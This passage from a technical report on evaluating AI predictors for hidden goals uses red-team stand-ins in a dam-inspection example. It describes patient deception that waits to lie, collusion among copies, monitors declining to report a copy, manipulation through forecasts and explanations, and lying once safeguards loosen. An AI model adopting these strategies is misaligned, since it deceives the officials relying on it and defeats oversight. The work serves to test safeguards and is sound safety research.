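Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a stand-in can either gain one point from a small distortion in each of the next 100 answers, or answer them all honestly, gain the ministry's trust, and then tell one large lie. The lie has to be worth more than 173 points to justify the wait if γ = 0.99, and more than about 376,000 points if γ = 0.9, so in practice a stand-in with the lower γ never waits.

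The ministry asks 40 questions a month, so 100 answers take two and a half months. A patient stand-in that plans over 100 answers would look honest throughout a two-month test, while an impatient one would immediately reveal any weakness to small distortions. The evaluator needs both, and must test the patient one for as long as the period it plans for. The Scientist AI has no memory between questions, so its patience would be a rule tied to something in the question, such as the date or the size of the decision.

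Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that limiting an AI system to short planning horizons would reduce its ability to form dangerous plans. This helps less when a single answer is enough to cause harm. In the bank example, a predictor whose goal concerned only the next day could cause a bank run with one forecast.

### Goals shared by several copies

Copies of a predictor may work together if they share a goal. A goal about the world, such as "the dam at North is not inspected", is the same for every copy, but with a goal such as "my answer gets a high score", each copy cares about its own answer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives this difference as a reason that models that seek reward are generally safer than schemers with a common aim.

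The distinction matters most when one copy of a model checks another. Redwood expects a reward-seeking monitor to report misconduct by a copy of itself, since it gains nothing by staying silent and could lose reward if developers found out. It might stop reporting once attacks became too subtle for developers to recognize, because a correct report would then earn no reward. A model that wants to stay deployed has another reason to stay silent, because reporting its copy could lead developers to withdraw them both.

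If a stand-in's only goal is a good score for each answer, the copy that supplies the guardrail's risk estimates may answer honestly and block the attack. The safeguards would then look more effective than they would against copies working toward a shared goal. At least one stand-in should therefore have a goal about the world that it pursues in both its answers and its risk estimates. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave interactions between several to future work.

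### Justifying a small set

A reasonable set for the ministry might begin with two stand-ins that aim for a fatal dam failure, one patient and one impatient. A third would try to waste the extra inspections on the soundest dams, a harm that the fatal event doesn't cover. A fourth would try to persuade the ministry to cut its checks on the predictor, and a fifth would tell officials what they hope to hear. The red team could add 30 random goals, some in opposite pairs, and hide them from the blue team until the round is over.

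Each goal in such a set needs its own reason for being there, which the judge can examine beforehand. The set should not be justified by its resemblance to the goals predictors will have, because nobody knows how common each of those goals will be. The fatal event, as a goal, gives an upper limit on harm if the red team optimizes well. The other goals test what happens if the red team optimizes poorly, or if the limit is on the wrong harm.

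The random goals also help evaluators decide when to stop testing more of them. Suppose the 30 stand-ins expose five different weaknesses, three of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of weaknesses seen once by the number of trials. Here, the chance that the next random goal will expose a new weakness is about 3/30, or 10%. If every weakness has turned up several times, more goals of the same kind will probably add little.

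The estimate cannot account for goals outside the lottery. The ministry's random goals all concern which dams engineers inspect, but a predictor might have a goal concerning the price of land below the dams, which could fall whenever a high risk became public. It could pursue that goal through the same 480 answers a year, and an evaluation that recorded only inspections, faults and deaths would miss the damage to the landowners.

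## Experiments with people who receive forecasts and advice

A stand-in can cause harm only if somebody acts on its answers. The company in the approval example accepts every forecast as stated, but real readers may discount a forecast, misunderstand it or check it against something else. Randomized experiments give some idea of how often they do.

### Advisers with a hidden incentive

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. Unknown to them, a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of them chose one, about the share expected by chance. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the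 chatbot also had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book.

Both chatbots arranged the books in the same way, so the 34-percentage-point difference comes from what the second chatbot wrote. The stakes were low, since participants could swap their book for one dollar, and most participants in every group did.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, its advantage over the neutral chatbot fell from 34 points to 14, but the share of participants who reported noticing any bias also fell, from 22.3% to 14.6%. A red team faces a similar trade-off between influence and concealment, so it should try both a subtle stand-in and a forceful one.

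Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied advice that went against people's interests. Their 233 participants rated the options in hypothetical financial or emotional problems before and after talking to an assistant. In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with an assistant that secretly promoted one, and in 12.8% with a neutral assistant. In the financial problems, they did so in just over 60% of cases with the manipulative assistant. The figure for the neutral assistant is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics did not increase the harmful shifts, so a red-team stand-in may not need expert tactics either.

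*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, or read information cards that were also one-sided, so the results show what a conversation adds to a biased selection of facts. On public policy and finance, the conversations changed beliefs more than the cards did. On health, the model strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did, unless it had explicit instructions to manipulate. Participants could stake or give up a bonus of at most a few dollars.

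In the policy conversations, those instructions raised the share of responses containing manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change the effect on participants. Counting suspicious phrases alone would therefore be a poor way to measure the stand-in's influence.

### Probabilities without an explanation

A strict scaffold might release only a number. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a numerical forecast of a hypothetical Senate race, which gave the favoured candidate's expected share of the vote, chance of winning, or both. An expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw only the 87% expected 64.6%. Both numbers correctly summarised the same polls, so a predictor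 could make a race look close or one-sided, without a false statement, by choosing which number to put in its explanation.

Readers also pulled the forecast towards even odds. Those who saw an 87% chance of winning put the chance at 69.9% on average.

In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game with $15 each. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the displayed chance of winning was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The displayed vote share had no detectable effect. The evidence from real elections is less clear. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports a field experiment on perceived closeness during the 2010 elections for state governors. Westwood and colleagues list it among the postcard experiments that found no effect on turnout,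 but note that nobody could check whether people had read the cards.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients, with and without an AI's probabilities for each disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined judgement of five specialists. The radiologists moved towards its probabilities but gave them too little weight, and their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the probabilities made them more accurate when the AI's predictions were confident and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain.

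This is another reason to worry about coarsening, because it produces more forecasts in the uncertain middle range, where the radiologists would have done better without the AI.

### What an explanation adds

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared AI verdicts given with and without explanations. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise the rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. No money depended on participants' answers.

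Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone thus accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases, so a scaffold that removed every explanation would still have left most of the influence. GPT-3 was a much weaker writer than current models, whose explanations may have a larger effect.

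Later persuasion trials show that conversations can influence people much more. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factual richness of the AI's messages affected political attitudes more than personalization or model size did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with AI conversations about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

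The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, an increase of 16.2 points. A strategy that combined several techniques increased signing by 23.7 points. Restricting a predictor's explanations to factual statements would therefore remove only part of this influence. Evaluators should also record what readers do, because relying on a questionnaire about readers' beliefs could lead them to rank two stand-ins in the wrong order.

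### Do explanations expose bad advice?

An explanation gives people something to check, but whether this helps seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten problems, six of which the AI answered correctly. On verbal logic questions, with 20 people in each group, participants who saw an AI explanation corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer and 35.0% for those who saw probabilities for each option.

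On visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the errors and those with probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the difference could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment, 27 people saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left their accuracy about the same but made them more confident. One reason may be that readers can test a verbal argument step by step, while a fluent description of a pattern is harder to check against the picture.

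Experts are not reliably better at this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. But the AI was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). The advantage of seeing the reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the comparison was limited to cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the plain diagnosis (25–31%). When they saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses,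 they followed a wrong first choice in at least 63% of cases.

A 2023 trial tested systematically biased advice, which is closer to a hidden goal. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that hospital clinicians in 13 American states saw AI predictions with or without explanations. Some explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations did not help the clinicians recover from a serious fall in accuracy.

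In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), people forecast future events more accurately with assistants that gave probabilities and reasons than with a weaker assistant that gave no forecasts. One of the helpful assistants was designed to give noisy advice, but its users' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people using the better one. Its users may have filtered out the noise, or the advice may not have been bad enough to matter.

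Explanations can even make a true claim less convincing. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people read arguments for answers to common-sense questions. The arguments made implausible answers seem more plausible but lowered people's ratings of the most plausible ones. A stand-in meant to make engineers ignore an obvious warning might therefore do better by arguing that the warning is correct.

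In most of these experiments, the bad advice came from an honest mistake or a fixed bias, and its explanation often had a visible flaw. A capable predictor with a hidden goal could look for explanations without such flaws. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones, although false explanations were less convincing when their reasoning did not support the verdict.

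### Warnings and second sources

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to reduce its influence on their opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The shift was 6.3 points when a card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

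In the book experiment, by contrast, participants who received a warning and saw every sponsored book labelled still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, not significantly less than the 61.2% without a warning. Perhaps people have less reason to resist persuasion when choosing between unfamiliar books than when forming a political opinion.

Both warnings told people what the chatbot was promoting. Nobody can write such a warning about a goal that is still hidden, so a ministry could only tell its engineers that the predictor might have one. An evaluator can compare this general warning with one that reveals the stand-in's actual goal, to measure how much the protection depends on people knowing the goal.

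Evaluators can also train the people who receive forecasts. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did an AI-literacy exercise in which they played a language model being trained had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The evaluator should check that training does not also make people reject honest forecasts.

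The hidden-incentive trials gave participants no second adviser. Akbulut and colleagues even prevented participants from leaving the browser window, to keep them from discovering that the organizations in the study were fictitious. In some conditions of the X-ray experiment, radiologists did have another source, the patient's clinical history, which improved their accuracy. But they treated the AI's probabilities as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Two predictors trained on the same data could mislead readers similarly, because their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it is.

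### What the experiments leave open

Most of these interactions lasted minutes, and the petition conversations averaged seven minutes. An engineer, however, might use a predictor for years and come to rely on it, or learn how it usually behaves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the protection from a warning could fade once people have seen it many times.

Researchers cannot ethically expose participants to serious harm, so low stakes are hard to avoid in these experiments. An engineer who could be responsible for a dam failure may check a forecast more carefully than a shopper checks a book recommendation. But the engineer may also have hundreds of forecasts to read, so it is unclear whether the engineer or the shopper would be easier to mislead.

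The advisers also did not have to stay calibrated. A chatbot can praise every sponsored book, while calibration would limit how far a predictor could exaggerate. But a long record of calibrated forecasts could earn a predictor more trust than a chatbot gets in seven minutes.

An experiment based on the approval example could measure both effects. Participants would approve or block 100 proposed actions, score points on the company's scale of gains and losses, and learn every outcome. One group would receive honest forecasts, and the other would receive calibrated forecasts from a stand-in whose goal is to get actions approved. People who followed the honest forecasts would earn about 48 points, while those who followed the stand-in's would earn none. The experiment would show how many people noticed and how long they took.

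### Human or simulated recipients

If the recipient is a program that approves every action with a forecast of 10% or less, the evaluator can test with that program instead of people. Human participants are necessary when the response depends on judgement, especially when the predictor writes explanations or withholds answers. Participants should come from the group that will use the predictor. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

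The number of people needed depends on the output. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups in which about half the people make a given choice, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 4/d².

By this calculation, an experiment needs about 34 people per group to detect an effect as large as the persuasive chatbot's, and about 840 to detect the 6.9-point effect in the voting game. Testing bare numbers on people may therefore require far more participants than testing explanations.

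Language models simulating readers are cheaper than human participants, but ordinary prompting is not enough to make them realistic. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave models a persona matched to each human participant and the same information, but the models simulated the participants' belief updates poorly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary simulated readers scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference. A simulation that explicitly tracked the reader's beliefs in a network of probabilities scored 81.

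Simulated readers can match real people on average but still miss the individuals who matter most. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated respondents don't show the full variation of a human population, and one unusually trusting official may be enough to cause the harm event. Simulated readers can also change the adviser's behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' synthetic dialogues, the model used manipulative tactics more often than with real people.

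Simulated readers that have been checked against people are suitable for the thousands of runs needed to study rare harms, and for comparing two versions of the safeguards. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) suggests how to do the check. It gives models arguments that people have already read and compares the models' judgements with whether those people changed their minds. An evaluator could do the same with a sample of the stand-in's answers, leaving some out of the data used to build the simulation.

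### When the guess about trust is wrong

Suppose the company's reviewers do not fully trust the forecasts, so they average each one with the known overall risk of 13.2% and approve an action if the result is at most 10%. They then approve an action only if its forecast is 6.8% or lower. A calibrated stand-in that knows this can disguise about 12 risky actions per hundred proposals instead of 24.

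| Readers in the test | Forecast used as a disguise | Actions approved | Expected harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust forecasts fully | 10% | 84 | 8.4 |
| Trust forecasts fully | 6.8% | 72.4 | 4.9 |
| Give forecasts half the weight | 6.8% | 72.4 | 4.9 |
| Give forecasts half the weight | 10% | 0 | 0 |

If the simulated readers half trust the forecasts but real readers trust them fully, the test will find at most 4.9 harms when 8.4 are possible. Simulating readers who are more trusting than the real ones exaggerates the danger and may lead the company to add safeguards it does not need, but this is usually the safer error.

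In the last row, the red team wrongly assumes that reviewers fully trust the forecasts. Its stand-in disguises actions with forecasts of 10%, and the reviewers, who only half trust the forecasts, block everything. The safeguards appear perfect, although a stand-in with better information about the reviewers would have caused 4.9 harms. The red team should therefore see results from a pilot study of the forecasts' readers before it builds the stand-in. The evaluator can then repeat the test at several levels of trust, with a stand-in tuned to each.

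The evaluation also passes when reviewers have very little trust in the forecasts. But if they give the forecasts less than about 29% of the weight, they block even actions with an honest forecast of 2%, so the predictor has no value to the company.

The pilot should include people who have worked with an honest predictor for some months, because newcomers may be more sceptical than the reviewers who will read the forecasts a year after deployment.

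## Evidence from prediction systems in use

Schools, hospitals, banks and employment offices already act on statistical predictions, and researchers have measured how much some of these predictions affect outcomes. Nobody has shown that any of the systems below has a hidden goal, but their effects indicate how much influence a predictor with such a goal could exploit.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can steer the people who use its platform. For a predictor, it can be written as

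P = max over s of (1/n) Σ_u E|z_s(u) − z₀(u)|.

The sum runs over n cases u, such as the ministry's dams. The outcome of a case is z₀(u) under a reference policy, for example always abstaining, and z_s(u) if the predictor follows answering strategy s. For yes-or-no outcomes, P is the largest average share of cases whose outcome the predictor can change.

If a predictor's hidden goal is worth one point for every case that ends a certain way, the predictor can gain at most P points per case over the reference. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar limit for a system that only pursues accuracy. Such a system can reduce its expected loss by at most 4LP by steering people instead of just fitting past data, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. For the Brier score, L is 1 if only yes-or-no outcomes can change, so a predictor with P = 0.01 can improve its score by at most 0.04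 through steering.

The result depends on which outcome the evaluator measures. A forecast cannot change whether it rains, but a false forecast of dry weather could lead the ministry to leave a reservoir too full. The evaluator should therefore measure the predictor's power over the harm event, or over a decision that leads to it, even if the predictor was asked about something else.

The predictor's measured power also depends on the reference policy. The ministry has 40 dams and ten extra inspections a month. If the reference is constant abstention, and abstention means no extra inspections, the predictor can change what happens to at most ten dams, so its power over inspections is 0.25. If the reference is an honest baseline, the predictor can move all ten inspections to other dams, which changes what happens to 20 dams and makes its power 0.5.

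Average power, like average accuracy, can hide a serious danger. If a predictor can decide whether one dam fails but has no influence on the other 39, its average power is only 0.025. The evaluator should therefore also calculate P separately for the most dangerous cases.

### Search rankings

The clearest field measurement comes from Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension and use it during their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results alone or rearranged them before the page appeared. It recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

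The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Shopping boxes appeared in only about 3% of cases, but in those cases the lower position, boxes and advertisements together cut the top result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result was listed first received the most clicks on average, so click records would seem to confirm almost any of these rankings. Google's order still contained some information, because the result it ranked first attracted more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

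The researchers recruited participants personally or by email rather than sampling at random, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places. Users also have almost nothing to lose when choosing a link, so these figures are probably a poor guide to how engineers or doctors respond to a forecast.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

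A prediction system can be accurate and still have little effect. Starting in 2012, Wisconsin gave its public schools a yearly estimate of each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, with a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these predictions with what happened to about 215,000 students.

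Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of the high-risk students. Overall, the scores underestimated students' chances of graduating on time but ranked them in roughly the right order. In a random pair of one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the student who graduated on time had the better score about 80% of the time.

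A useful warning should become less accurate, because schools would help the students it identifies. To test whether this happened, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the system's cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were almost alike, but only those on one side received the label. Among 1,888 such students, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

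These intervals include zero, but also effects that would matter a great deal to a school. The uncertainty comes partly from the method, which has to separate the jump at the cut-off from the general trend in graduation rates. Assuming about four in five of the 1,888 students graduated, assigning the labels at random would have roughly halved the standard error.

A 2014 federal trial had similarly modest results. About half of 73 schools adopted a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured.

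One possible explanation is that the schools lacked the guidance or resources to act on the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded how Wisconsin's schools responded. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) analyses such programmes theoretically and finds that expanding the capacity to screen people helps more than improving the predictions, unless the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

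Users' capacity to act on a predictor's recommendations probably places a similar limit on how far it can advance a hidden goal. A predictor that recommends inspections has little power if the ministry has no engineers to send. If the ministry later hires 50 engineers, the predictor becomes much more powerful, so the evaluator needs to measure its power again.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

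*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that a medical forecast can either prevent or help cause the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a patient will soon return to hospital may lead to follow-up care that prevents the return. A forecast that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer clinic that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy. It decides to treat only patients with a good chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects and lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best.

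Suppose half of a clinic's patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of these survive with treatment but only 20% without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% survive with or without treatment. The clinic used to treat everyone, so a model trained on its records predicts 40% survival for the first group and 70% for the second. If the clinic then stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, overall survival falls from 55% to 45%.

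Yet the model now appears better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors. Before the change, a randomly chosen survivor ranked above a randomly chosen non-survivor 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards, the figure was 75%, because the patients with poor forecasts actually did worse. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions and confirm it in simulations, though they did not study real patients.

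A calibration check would reveal the change in this example, since only 20% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival now survive. In their simple setting, which has two groups of patients and a separate forecast for each, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed either group's outcomes. But if one forecast covered several groups, harm to some could cancel benefits to others and leave the model calibrated.

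Retraining can also hide the harm. A new model trained on the clinic's later records would predict 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours, and it would be correct for as long as doctors withheld treatment from them.

### Polls, markets and public forecasts

Evidence about attempts to move prediction markets is mostly anecdotal. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a case on the betting site PredictIt before Michigan's 2018 Senate election. An unknown polling firm, apparently set up by PredictIt users, published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. The price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then closed the day at 70.

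The market recovered about half of the fall within a day. Other news may also have affected the price, and a price change does not show that the election itself was affected. The poll may have had some influence beyond the market, because Kid Rock shared it and later said he would take a "hard look" at running, but nobody knows what he would have done without it.

Public forecasts may also influence a few people in important positions. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress shortly before the 2016 presidential election that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that assuming she would win had been a factor in his decision. Election forecasts favoured Clinton, but how much they contributed to Comey's assumption is unknown. A survey of ordinary voters would miss any such influence.

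### Estimating power before deployment

An evaluator can assign forecasts at random to test whether they change outcomes. Randomization matters because a good forecaster gives different forecasts to cases that would have turned out differently anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) develop this method for yes-or-no predictions in *Actions Have Consequences* and apply it while developers are still collecting data.

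If the outcome occurs at rate a₀ in one group and a₁ in the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

N = χ² × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²],

where χ² is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. The next table applies the formula to some of the effects discussed so far.

| Effect | Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Cases per group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank run, after a forecast of 10% or 90% | 10% | 90% | 3 |
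| Clicks on the top search result, moved down or not | 24% | 43% | 47 |
| A five-point change | 20% | 25% | 536 |
| A one-point change | 20% | 21% | 12,500 |
| A rare harm event | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,800 |

Detecting the effect with 80% probability would again take about twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl found in simulations that even 10,000 cases per group were too few to reliably detect very small effects.

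The test also assumes that a forecast has the same effect on everyone. If a warning helped half of its readers and harmed the other half by the same amount, the average would not change and the test would detect no effect. The evaluator can reduce this risk by testing important groups separately, though each group then needs enough cases.

The unit of random assignment has to match the way a forecast influences outcomes. Showing one depositor in a thousand a forecast that gives a 90% chance of a bank run would barely affect the bank, while showing it to everyone could ruin the bank. The survey *Performative Prediction* links individual effects to performative power only if people don't affect one another. When they do, the evaluator has to randomize whole banks, towns or hospitals.

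Nobody could ethically announce random forecasts of bank runs, so the evaluator needs simulated depositors to test those. For less dangerous questions, the evaluator could give only some teams access to the predictor, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for clinical models. This measures the effect of using the predictor as it is, but not the effect it could have if it gave different answers. To study that, the evaluator could show a stand-in's answers to simulated teams that behave like the real ones.

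An earlier trial may help when a new one is impractical. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial of older models to calculate upper and lower limits on the effect of an untested one. It assumes that correct predictions never lead to worse outcomes than incorrect ones, and that people follow a more accurate model more closely, which makes its correct predictions more helpful and its errors more harmful.

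An evaluator could try to treat a stand-in as the untested model, but Zhang and colleagues also assume that a prediction does not change the true answer. That is reasonable when diagnosing pneumonia but not when predicting a bank run. A stand-in can also do harm with correct forecasts, as the choice between forecasts of 10% and 90% shows.

Small pilots can also make a predictor look more accurate than it will be in wider use. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) discusses employment services that predict which job seekers will remain unemployed and use the predictions to allocate scarce training places. In a hypothetical example, Germany's service tests a new model in Bavaria before using it nationwide. In the worst case, people in the pilot react in ways that confirm the predictions, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong.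 The paper proves upper limits on the resulting error, and these limits rise as the predictions influence more people.

Developers can also increase a predictor's influence gradually. The method in Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, starts with a decision threshold that is certainly safe and loosens it step by step. It accepts a new threshold only if

estimated loss + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the step ≤ the permitted loss.

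The estimated loss uses data collected under the previous threshold, and the last term on the left allows for how changing the threshold alters people's behaviour. If the permitted loss is 5%, the estimate is 2% and the sampling margin is 1%, the allowance for changed behaviour can be at most 2%. The developer has to choose a τ larger than the true sensitivity, which is usually unknown.

This guarantee requires losses to shift gradually as the threshold changes. A predictor with a hidden goal could answer honestly while the threshold was strict and start lying once it was loose enough, which would make losses jump. A gradual rollout therefore can't replace testing with a red-team stand-in that waits for a loose threshold before lying.

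### Where to concentrate the evaluation

Experiments with particular forecasts or rankings give only lower limits on performative power, which depends on the strongest strategy available. Wisconsin's uncertain result, for example, concerns a change of label for students near a cut-off. We can't infer from it what would have happened if the system had labelled every struggling student low-risk.

To argue that a predictor's power is near zero, the evaluator needs an upper limit on that power, which can come from the decisions the answers can affect. If the ministry uses a forecast only to choose the order of two inspections on the same day, the worst answer can delay an inspection by no more than a few hours. A predictor whose answers go into an archive that nobody opens for ten years has almost no power during those years.

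For such uses, a brief check that the limit holds may be enough. The evaluator can assign most of the simulated runs and human participants to uses where answers could change a severe outcome. Fybish and Susnjak propose sorting prediction systems by the strength of their influence and its impact, and an evaluator could sort individual questions in the same way. A question about closing a dam would rank near the top even if the ministry asked it only once a year.

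Limits that hold for each user separately may not hold for all users together. Hardt and colleagues show that firms with little power individually can have much more if they collude. Likewise, one investor who follows a forecast may hardly affect a startup, but a thousand investors who consult copies of the same predictor could decide whether the startup survives. The evaluator should estimate the copies' combined power whenever they could share a goal.

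In some economic models, personalization increases a firm's power, while competitors and outside options reduce it. A ministry could apply this by keeping a second source of forecasts and giving every engineer the same answer. It could then test whether the red-team stand-in's influence falls.

### What field records show about intent

The search experiment measured an effect central to a legal case but could not establish a motive. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A rival moved down one place would lose the same number of clicks whether Google wanted to help its own service or believed that another result was more useful.

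In Wisconsin's records, among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. Schools that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students at equal risk. The developers had trained ordinary models to minimize errors on past data, and Perdomo and colleagues treat the difference as a calibration problem for developers to fix. The same pattern could easily look deliberate, though, and a red team could have built a stand-in to produce it.

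A badly wrong forecast may still be honest. In the summer of 2014, a widely reported projection put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if there was no further intervention. The epidemic was far smaller, and commentators later credited the projection with helping to trigger the international response. A forecaster who deliberately exaggerated to provoke that response could have left the same record of forecast and outcome.

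More data of the same kind will not always help distinguish an honest predictor from one with a hidden goal. Suppose an honest system releases the 10% forecast for every threatened bank because its scaffold is set to choose the lowest risk, while another predictor gives 10% because it has a hidden goal of keeping banks from failing. The forecasts, the depositors' reactions and the outcomes are identical, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations stays at one however many banks the record covers.

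Repeated favours to one party can be informative if the honest choice would not favour anyone. Suppose each of ten forecasts had two equally accurate answers, one good for firm A and one good for its rival, and the scaffold was supposed to choose between them by tossing a coin. The probability that all ten choices would favour firm A by chance is 1 in 1,024. The investigator should name the firm before looking at the choices, because a search through 1,000 unrelated firms would turn up about one such pattern by luck.

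Swapping the names of two similar firms, as in the earlier test with two dams, provides better evidence than a passive record. But even if the forecasts follow the names, the predictor might have learned this bias from its data without pursuing any goal. The evaluator would also have to change the readers' incentives and see whether the bias changes in response.

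## What passing the evaluation would establish

Suppose the ministry's safeguards keep the risk of a fatal dam failure below the pass mark with every stand-in. The ministry now wants to use the real predictor, so it needs an argument that leads from the stand-ins to that predictor. In full, the argument is:

1. The safeguards kept the risk of the harm event below the pass mark with every stand-in in the test.
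2. The stand-ins were at least as good at forecasting, and at getting round the safeguards, as the real predictor is.
3. Their goals included one that leads to at least as much harm as any hidden goal the real predictor may have.
4. The questions, readers and safeguards in deployment will resemble those in the test.
5. The real predictor can influence the world only through outputs that the stand-ins also had.
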